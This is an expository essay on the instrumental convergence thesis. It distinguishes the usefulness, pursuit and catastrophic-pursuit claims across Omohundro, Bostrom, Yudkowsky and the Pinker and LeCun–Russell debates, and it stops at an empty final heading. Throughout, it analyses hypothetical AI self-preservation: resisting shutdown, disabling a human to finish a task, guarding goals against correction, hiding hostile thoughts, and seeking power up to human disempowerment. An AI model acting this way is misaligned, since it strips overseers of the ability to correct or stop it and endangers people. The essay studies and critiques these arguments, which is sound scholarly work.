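# Weak and strong versions of the instrumental convergence thesis

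## The claim that power is useful and the claim that AI will pursue it

The instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about what intelligent agents with very different aims have in common. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to make as many paperclips as possible would both do better with more money, more computing power and a longer working life. In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the thesis serves as a premise in arguments that advanced AI systems could be dangerous even if nobody intends them to be. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward the underlying idea in 2008, and Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

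The instrumental convergence thesis can mean that certain things, such as survival, resources and power, would help with most goals, or that capable AI systems will pursue those things. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the dispute about the thesis is over how far the first supports the second.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal. The distinction is far older than AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates a closely related one between kinds of goodness. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. The chain has to end at something whose goodness does not derive from anything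 further. Goals form similar chains. A law student wants to pass her exams so that she can practise, to practise so that she can earn a living, and to earn a living so that she can look after her family. If she wants to look after her family for its own sake, that is a final goal.

A final goal need not be sensible or good. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People often value their own survival for its own sake. The AI calculating pi might not, but it could still have a reason to keep running, since it will calculate no more decimals once it stops. Filing a tax return, another of Bostrom's examples, is an instrumental goal that many people share but hardly anyone has for its own sake.

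Every version of the thesis concerns only artificial agents, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes very roughly as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that most technology works without desires, except in a loose, metaphorical sense, and asks why intelligent technology should be different. He then sets this worry aside for the sake of argument, as most of the literature does.

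### Three claims of rising strength

The usefulness claim is that having certain means (survival, resources, power) would help achieve most final goals. The pursuit claim is that capable agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue those means. The catastrophic pursuit claim is that such agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently disempower humanity. Gallow distinguishes the first two claims, and Thorstad (2026) adds the third in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

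A law degree shows how each step can fail even when the one before it holds. The degree is required to practise law in many places, and it would help with many other plans, such as running a business, standing for office or fighting a landlord. Yet few people take one. It takes years and a good deal of money, some students fail, and a baker with a dispute over her lease can hire a lawyer for an afternoon. People can recognise how useful the degree would be and still decide against it after considering what it requires and what else they could do.

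Suppose now that law degrees became so cheap that nearly everyone applied for one. Applicants would not necessarily blackmail examiners or injure rivals to get a place. Fear of punishment would restrain some of them, but most also care about other people and about fairness, and wanting the degree doesn't stop them caring. So many people can pursue something while very few cause harm in pursuing it.

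The usefulness claim is about what would be good to have, ignoring what an agent must do or give up to get it. Whether an agent pursues power depends on what it must do or give up, its chance of success and its alternatives. Whether it would go to catastrophic lengths also depends on what else it cares about and how strongly. An AI system may differ from a law school applicant because it might acquire resources easily or lack the scruples that restrain most people. Each of these possibilities is a bridging premise, an added assumption that would take an argument from usefulness to pursuit or to catastrophic lengths, and each needs its own support.

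The usefulness claim is about most final goals, so single exceptions do not refute it. Gallow gives one such exception, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Amassing resources would only delay the delivery. The words "if successful" in the catastrophic claim mean that it is about what agents would attempt, not whether they could succeed.

### Expected utility

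Numbers make the gap between having and pursuing easier to see. The usual tool is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on:

EU(A) = P(o₁ if A) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if A) × U(o₂) + …

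The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she can expect 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

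If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the right choice is now to leave it at home. Knowing that an agent would rather have something than lack it is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, because its choice also depends on how strong that preference is and how likely each outcome is.

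The same calculation works for the baker. Suppose, with invented figures, that her life has a utility of 7 without a law degree and 10 with one, that trying for the degree lowers her utility by 4 whether or not she passes, and that her chance of passing is 90%. Trying has an expected utility of 0.9 × (10 − 4) + 0.1 × (7 − 4) = 5.7, and not trying has a utility of 7. The degree would be useful to her, but pursuing it would be irrational. If trying lowered her utility by only 1, its expected utility would be 8.7 and she should apply. Much of the argument over the pursuit claim is about which of these cases an advanced AI system would resemble.

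Utility in this sense reflects all of a person's preferences, so concern for others counts in the same way as a taste for money. If a person would rather give up his own life than let his child die, his utilities reflect that. An expected utility maximiser (an agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility) therefore need not be ruthless.

Most formal work on instrumental convergence assumes agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney makes this assumption too, and notes that it leaves final goals entirely open, because such an agent can rank outcomes in any order. He still calls the assumption substantive, and he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave as though it were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the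 prevailing account of instrumental rationality, but lists four difficulties for it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, so an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

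Bostrom argues that a system could be highly intelligent and still have the goal of counting sand, because by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Critics might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that this goal is pointless, or would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom replies that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a system could excel at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. That indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to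 be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow observes that a system trained for a particular task might be more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it could have had. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more radically that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, that evolved intelligence therefore has values built into it from the start, and that scenarios assuming an absolute separation of intelligence and values are highly unrealistic. Bostrom could largely accept this as a point about evolved minds. He expects even a space alien to have motives related to food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved, and he denies only that an artificial mind must share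 them. The objection has more force against a further assumption that often accompanies the thesis, that an advanced AI system's goals are unpredictable.

Instrumental convergence becomes important if an observer can infer almost nothing about an AI's final goals from the fact that it is highly intelligent. Bostrom thinks an observer could still predict the AI's behaviour without relying on convergence if its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended, or if it were a digital copy of a human brain and inherited human motives. Where neither applies, convergence might still make prediction possible. If nearly every final goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, an observer can expect it to seek resources without knowing its goal. Bostrom thinks this method becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise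 its instrumental reasons. He does not think it yields detailed forecasts. An observer might be able to predict that a system will seek resources, but not how, since a superintelligence could think of plans that no human would.

### What a forecast of danger requires

Power can be useful to an AI system even if the system never tries to get it, so the claim that power is useful does not by itself predict how AI systems will behave. Gallow therefore holds that any argument that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligent agent depends on the claim that the agent will pursue power.

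Tarsney argues that even if agents with most final goals do seek power by default, such an argument has two further requirements. First, developers must be unable to tell with much confidence, before releasing a system, whether they have trained the tendency out of it. This is supported by orthogonality, since high intelligence does not guarantee harmless goals, and by the supposed difficulty of alignment, the task of giving a system the goals its makers intend. Second, a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities must be catastrophic. Its success might consist in humanity's loss of control, it might use its power for terrible ends, or its best way of gaining power might be to kill or enslave the people who could threaten it. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, particularly because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

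The amount of power pursued also matters. An employee who wants a monthly salary is pursuing a modest form of power and threatens nobody. Thorstad concludes that even the pursuit claim is too weak for an argument that ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and that such an argument requires the catastrophic version.

### Names for the claims

Bostrom claims in a single sentence both that certain goals are useful and that AI will pursue them, and later authors have used the name "instrumental convergence" for either claim. Thorstad cites three works, by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, that define it purely in terms of what is useful. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, use it for the claim that we can expect a superintelligence to pursue certain instrumental goals even if we do not know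 its ultimate ones. Gallow reserves it for the related claim that it will likely be *rational* for a superintelligence to pursue them. These last two claims coincide only if a superintelligence does what is instrumentally rational, which most authors assume it will.

| Claim | Gallow's name | Thorstad's name | Others who call it "instrumental convergence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness claim | Convergent instrumental value thesis | Goal Realization | Bales and colleagues; Dung; Ngo and Bales |
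| Pursuit claim | Instrumental convergence thesis (in terms of what is rational) | Goal Pursuit | Southan and colleagues |
| Catastrophic pursuit claim | No separate name | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | None of these authors |

Tarsney's terms "weakly", "strictly" and "absolutely" instrumentally convergent belong to a different scale. He imagines an expected utility maximiser choosing between two options, one of which gives it more power. Its goals are randomly generated, to represent our ignorance of what a real system will want. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. An even chance is enough for weak convergence, so "weakly convergent" is a poor name for the claim that power is useful. Even absolute convergence does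 not imply that an agent will pursue power catastrophically, since an agent might be certain to choose more computing time over less when it gives up nothing by doing so, yet never harm anyone.

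## How Omohundro and Bostrom worded the thesis, 2008–2014

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. His main example is a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These are predictions about what the robot will do, so they are a version of the pursuit claim. His reasons for them are mostly about what would help it play chess.

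### From self-improvement to drives

Omohundro's argument is easiest to follow in the ten-minute talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, which he published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its internal design. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. It has a strong reason to look for a better algorithm, which would improve its performance for the rest of its existence. But a careless change might alter its goals, and the rest of its existence would then go badly by its present standards. It will therefore want to study itself in detail and clarify its goals before it changes anything.

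Omohundro doubts that designers could stop a system from changing its own code. If they block access to the code, the system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to editing its code, it might build a second machine to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of the existing code and edit that layer instead.

He then argues that self-improvement makes a system more rational in the economist's sense. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return by its own standards. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A rival could also offer such an agent a series of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose. Markets and natural selection put pressure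 only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, but a self-improving AI could look for all of its weaknesses and remove those it could fix without using too many resources, until it came close to being a perfectly rational economic agent.

Bostrom is more cautious about this step. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. He concludes that the threat of exploitation gives agents no strong general reason to remove every incoherence. This weakens Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems all approach the same design. It weakens his claims about resources less, because an agent can notice that it would play better chess on a faster computer without being perfectly coherent.

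The drives come last. A system that maximises a utility function will want to keep that function, since a later version of itself with a different one would work towards something else. It will also want to avoid destruction and to gain space, time, matter and energy, because having more of these resources helps with almost all goals. In a companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) had grouped the results into four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

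*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), a later restatement, most clearly shows the step from claiming that a subgoal is useful to claiming that agents will pursue it. Omohundro writes that most goals require resources and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. He concludes that a rational system "will therefore develop" subgoals of acquiring them. He says the chess robot's goal will motivate it to rob banks because it could use the money for chess books and tutors, and that the robot will become a killer if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it.

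These conclusions follow more easily in this example than they would in general, for two reasons. The robot cares only about chess, and Omohundro points out that its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. It also has nothing to lose by resisting. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if the roboticist unplugs it for good. Even a 1% chance of stopping him would give it 100 more wins on average, so it should resist. If he instead wants to switch it off for one night, which would lose it 10 wins, and will scrap it if it resists and fails, cooperating gives it 9,990 wins. Resisting with a 90% chance of success gives it only 9,000 on average, so it should let him switch it off, even though its goal and the usefulness of staying on are the same in both cases.

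### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

In 2008, Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". An agent can have a tendency without acting on it, as when somebody feels hungry during a meeting and stays in her seat. In 2013, he called drives tendencies that "will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them", which is closer to the pursuit claim but includes an exception.

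The strength of the definition depends on what counts as counteracting a drive. If the drawbacks or risks of seeking resources count, the claim is only that agents seek resources unless they have a better option, which adds little to the usefulness claim. If only a deliberate precaution counts, the definition implies something bolder, that every advanced system will seek resources unless its makers took such a precaution. Omohundro seems to intend the bolder reading, since the remedies he proposes are to build cooperative goals into AI systems and to surround them with laws and enforcement.

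Some of his own examples fit that reading badly. In 2013 he suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept changes that preserved some of its goals rather than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. In each case the system gives way because its circumstances make that the better choice, not because a designer has counteracted its drive to preserve its goals.

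In the talk, Omohundro lists three further exceptions to goal preservation, which he considers odd. A system might have a utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might delete parts of its utility function to save storage. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Exceptions like these may explain why, in the 2008 abstract, Omohundro expects drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" but says only that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions.

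The word "drive" has also drawn criticism. Bostrom finds it short and evocative but thinks it suggests a felt urge that people can sometimes overcome by willpower. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what Omohundro describes are actions, not drives or goals. Omohundro later offered a version without the word. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that if your goal is to play good chess and you can't play while switched off, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This wording describes what a chess-playing robot has reason to do, and concluding that the robot will do it requires a further assumption.

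### Bostrom's three statements

Bostrom says his treatment differs from Omohundro's in some substantial ways. He states the thesis three times in his 2012 paper, with varying strength. In the abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". He opens the section on convergence by claiming that some instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent", because they are useful for achieving almost any final goal.

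In the formal statement, which comes next, certain instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The statement continues, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Gallow later criticized the inference from the first part, the usefulness claim, to the second, which is about what agents are likely to pursue.

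"Many" is also much weaker than "almost any". If a hundred thousand out of a million possible agents sought resources, that would be many, but someone who knew nothing else about a particular agent should still expect it not to seek them. To predict what a superintelligence will do without knowing its final goals, Bostrom needs "almost any" or something close to it.

He supports the inference by arguing that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. A simple program that would benefit from more memory may be unable to recognise that memory exists, while a superintelligence would be unlikely to overlook it. But an intelligent agent is also better at recognising when something useful is not worth pursuing. The chess robot that faces one night without power, for example, needs some intelligence to see that it should cooperate. Greater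 intelligence therefore makes an agent more likely to pursue what it has most reason to pursue, but whether that includes seeking power is a separate question.

Bostrom does consider what an agent must give up to acquire resources. A superintelligence with mature technology could build a self-copying probe and then settle much of the universe using roughly the resources needed for the first launch. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little value to it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided that doing so required no relevant sacrifice and it had no better option. These arguments come much closer than the formal statement to supporting the claim that agents would actually pursue resources, but they apply mainly to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide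 global policy by itself.

Bostrom's cautions at the end of his discussion limit the thesis further. Agents that cannot easily gather and use resources may often find that doing so is not worth the effort. An agent that competes with others of similar power may find that they have already taken everything within reach. If a superintelligence cannot rule out powerful rivals, it faces strategic considerations that may qualify his examples in important ways, and he says nobody yet fully understands them. It might also suspect that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Yet when he warns that a superintelligence's particular plans would be hard to foresee, he treats its pursuit of the convergent values as predictable and omits the "likely" of his formal statement. He also raises exceptions for each of the individual subgoals.

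### Catastrophe as the default outcome

In the conclusion of the 2012 paper, Bostrom links the thesis to danger for humanity. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats if it could. Humans might be threats, and they are certainly made of usable matter. The agent might cooperate with people while that served its goal, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom does not estimate how often this condition would hold. He concludes that we cannot blithely assume such an agent would leave human interests alone, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it would harm them.

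Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the thesis a larger role. The formal statement is almost the same as the paper's, except that it has a broad spectrum of agents, rather than "many", likely to pursue the convergent values. Bostrom combines the thesis with two other premises in a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. The first is that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that its final goals might have nothing to do with human welfare. If the convergence thesis is also true, the superintelligence would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. Since human bodies are made of useful atoms, and people depend on many other nearby resources, he concludes that humanity could easily become extinct.

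Bostrom presents this only as the outline of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, and he concedes that it has loose ends. Developers might prevent the system from gaining a decisive advantage, or they might shape its goals so that achieving them would also be good for people. Both of these loose ends concern the other premises. In this passage he gives no similar warning about the step from having a reason to acquire resources to acquiring them at humanity's expense, although the argument also depends on that step. Much like Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted", "default" describes what happens if nobody manages to prevent it.

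### The Arbital entry

A stricter definition appears in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry from about 2016 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, wrote for an online encyclopaedia. He divides an agent's possible policies into those that belong to some general class X, such as acquiring resources, and those that do not. For an agent with utility function Uₖ, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility:

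πₖ = argmax over π of E[Uₖ | π]

X is instrumentally convergent if πₖ belongs to X for at least 90% of utility functions. To define that percentage, Yudkowsky suggests taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language and keeping those that could work as utility functions an agent could feasibly pursue. He calls the 90% threshold arbitrary. Nobody is expected to do the count, only to judge intuitively how it would come out.

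Because this definition refers to the best policy, it already takes alternatives into account. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would be more useful to a traveller than doing nothing, but she should still buy the $400 ticket. Yudkowsky concludes that a strategy is not convergent just because it would help with most goals. It must also be true that, for most goals, no policy outside the class does better. He thinks acquiring resources passes this test because the class is so broad. Some other method could easily be better than mining with pickaxes, but a plan that acquired no resources at all would rarely be best. He argues that for any plan that makes paperclips, there is another that uses one more joule of energy and makes slightly more of them.

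According to the entry, the claim covers a large majority of goals but fails for an agent with a limited task and a penalty for affecting the world too much. Agents don't need a separate urge to acquire resources, just as people on aeroplanes don't need an urge to buy plane tickets. They also wouldn't follow a fixed rule. A chess program usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one to win, and a paperclip maximiser would not dismantle a working paperclip factory for its metal. In a note on planned revisions, Yudkowsky writes that the proposition is "convergent pressure, not convergent decision".

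He also denies that the claim is a forecast, because it describes the whole space of possible agents and developers might deliberately build one of the few exceptions. Even if 90% of short programs favour a strategy, the probability that a real system will favour it may differ, since developers do not choose an AI's goals by drawing programs at random. Yet elsewhere in the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky expects that an AI that understands its situation will by default avoid shutdown, resist changes to its utility function and hide hostile thoughts. He thought the machine learning systems of 2016 were not yet advanced enough to behave this way.

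Other summaries dropped most of these qualifications. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* states the thesis in its strongest form, that all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals, but then allows rare exceptions, such as an AI that destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goals can take over. The table groups the main wordings by claim and orders each group roughly from the widest quantifier to the narrowest.

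| Claim | Quantifier | Wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Almost all goals | More resources help an agent achieve them | Omohundro, 2008 talk |
| Usefulness | Almost any final goal | Some objectives are useful for achieving it | Bostrom, opening of the section on convergence |
| Usefulness | Most goals | They require physical and computational resources | Omohundro, 2013 |
| Usefulness | A wide range of goals and situations | Attaining certain things raises the chance of success | Bostrom, formal statement |
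| Pursuit | All, with rare exceptions | Advanced AIs will pursue the instrumental goals | LessWrong Wiki |
| Pursuit | Any design | Drives will appear unless explicitly counteracted | Omohundro, 2008 paper |
| Pursuit | Almost all systems | They will protect their utility functions | Omohundro, 2008 abstract |
| Pursuit | Almost any intelligent agent | It is likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals | Bostrom, opening of the section on convergence |
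| Pursuit | Most imaginable designs | They would pursue a convergent strategy by default | Arbital |
| Pursuit | Agents with any of a wide range of goals | They will pursue similar intermediary goals | Bostrom, abstract |
| Pursuit | Many intelligent agents | They are likely to pursue the convergent values | Bostrom, formal statement |
| Catastrophic pursuit | Some agents, in some situations | An agent calculating pi would turn on humanity if it expected more digits that way | Bostrom, conclusion |
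| Catastrophic pursuit | One agent, the first superintelligence | It would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit, and human extinction could easily follow | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

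## The public dispute over survival drives, 2015–2023

In the years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, several well-known scientists publicly rejected its warnings. Defenders of the convergence thesis often replied that these critics were attacking a strawman. In their view, the critics were denying that machines would have an inborn lust for power, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that machines would seek power because it helps with other goals. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, complained that on a 2017 panel in Brussels, the psychologist Steven Pinker made an error that Häggström had tried to prevent minutes earlier by explaining instrumental and final goals.

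Defenders can fairly accuse a critic of attacking a strawman if no defender has made the claim the critic rejects and the defenders' argument would hold if the critic were right. Defenders must likewise address the claim the critic is making. If a critic doubts that AI systems will behave in a certain way, showing that the behaviour would be useful to those systems does not answer the doubt. Critics in this dispute denied, at various times, that AI has an innate urge to dominate, that survival would be useful to it, and that real systems would try to survive because survival is useful.

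### Pinker's objection

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that people who fear an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, some humans want to dominate others because natural selection shaped human brains that way, and engineers need not build the same desire into a machine.

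Bostrom could accept all of this. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom also defends. Pinker's essay was one of nearly 200 replies that the website Edge collected to a question about thinking machines. Omohundro also wrote one, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, in which he repeats his argument that avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources would serve most systems' goals. His argument does not assume an inborn urge.

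The computer scientist Daniel Hillis held the view that Pinker attacked, predicting in the same collection that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power", like their makers. But the convergence argument doesn't depend on that view, so the strawman charge against Pinker is fair on this point. The mistake matters most in his answer to why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. He says that machines need not be domineering, but a machine with no interest in dominating anybody might still disable a safeguard that slowed its work.

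The charge does not apply to Pinker's second objection. In 2015 he also wrote that engineers would build in common-sense safeguards, as they do with table saws, and that slow progress would give them time to learn from mistakes. He developed this in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he considers an AI that takes a goal too literally and floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its makers meant.

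Pinker denies that real systems would act on the usefulness of power, a claim that defenders do make and that their argument depends on. His prediction about engineers could turn out to be right. His point about the AI is weaker. He says that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a system can only balance the goals it has, and by his own account intelligence does not supply them. An AI could understand that the townspeople don't want to drown and still give their wishes no weight.

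Pinker also accused the other side of a "two-step" in an email that makes up most of Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He says people imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then point out that it must have safeguards. He grants that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but says that this is exactly why nobody would build one. The complaint is fair against anyone who predicts danger only because an AI without safeguards would be dangerous, but it does not answer someone who gives reasons to expect the safeguards to fail.

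### Russell's coffee-fetching robot

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems did not evolve. As an example, they cited female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent yet live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. They found the opposing view, that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, in films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. They concluded that people dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover, but they never discussed instrumental goals. Their argument therefore counters the evolutionary reason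 to expect a machine to protect itself, but not the reason Omohundro gave.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where a commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out this omission. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then described a small decision model to make the point. The LessWrong forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the conversation.

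Russell's model is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot would otherwise succeed for certain, its expected reward is:

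- 1 − p if it leaves the human alone
- 1 if it presses the button first

The robot should press the button whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million, because 1 is then greater than 1 − p. The robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee, and Russell stresses that nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

The model shows that an agent can have a reason to protect itself, and even to disable a person, without any built-in urge to do so. "AI will not try to survive" therefore does not follow from "AI has no survival instinct". The model also illustrates the usefulness claim, and the same reasoning applies easily to other goals, since a robot that is switched off cannot finish most tasks. Within the model, the usefulness of survival is even enough to make the robot pursue it, but that is because pressing the button carries no penalty, always works and has no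 consequences that matter to the robot.

Suppose instead that pressing lowers the expected reward by c. This could represent a penalty for harming people, the risk of retaliation or the time it takes. Pressing is now worth 1 − c, so the robot should press only if c is smaller than p. With a penalty of 0.01 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being switched off, it should not press. If that chance rises to 5%, it should. Whether a real robot would behave like Russell's depends on how large c is in practice, and on whether designers can make the penalty large enough for situations they did not foresee.

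Russell sometimes conflated the claim that survival is useful to a machine with the claim that the machine will pursue it. In a *Vanity Fair* interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false". He said that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve its own existence, and then that a machine whose coffee run you threaten is "going to kill you", since it must counter any risk to the coffee. The first statement is a version of the usefulness claim and is hard to deny. The second is a prediction of lethal behaviour, and it follows only if killing you would set back the machine's goals less than the risk you pose to the coffee.

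### What LeCun and Zador denied

LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and yet give them foolish objectives with no safeguards. He gave five reasons for not worrying:

1. The robot's interest in surviving disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
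3. Designers would keep a way of adding new terms when they saw bad behaviour.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person can die from a virus.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources.

According to the first reason, survival is useful only while the task lasts. This applies to an agent that regards its task as finished, but Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps rechecking its count and might never reach that point. According to the second and third, real systems would not act on the usefulness of survival. The last two are reasons a dangerous machine might fail. Its failure could prevent a catastrophe, but that is no reason to think the machine would not attempt one.

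The third reason also assumes that an agent would let people add terms to its objective. If the convergence thesis is right, the agent has reason to preserve its goals, and therefore to stop them. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, similarly suggested that future systems might be able to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives instead. Bengio replied that the learned judges in existing machine learning methods tend to be biased, so this would need much more research.

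LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he wrote, orangutans and other animals that live largely alone would try to dominate one another. The example is some evidence that intelligent creatures do not pursue everything that might be useful to them. But domination may bring an orangutan very little, or orangutans may not plan far enough ahead to seek it. Instrumental goals are also not inherently weak, since the robot in Russell's model disables the human for a purely instrumental reason.

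Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent would risk retaliation, and that people could build "protector robots" to defend themselves. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

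Russell answered that pressing the button is the optimal solution in the model as he had defined it, and compared Zador to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the numbers might have been a 3. Russell was right about the model, but Zador was asking how often the world resembles it. Russell had answered a doubt about how machines would behave by repeating that the behaviour is useful under the model's assumptions. Later critics would call this kind of retreat a motte-and-bailey, in which someone challenged on a bold claim defends a more modest one. Zador had also distorted Russell's case, since the robot in the model disables one person and does not exterminate humanity.

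Russell had a better reply to the force field, which is that people worried about AI also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's omnipotent robot still pursues its own survival and escapes human control, so his example counts only against the claim that it would kill to do so.

### Would anyone build such a machine?

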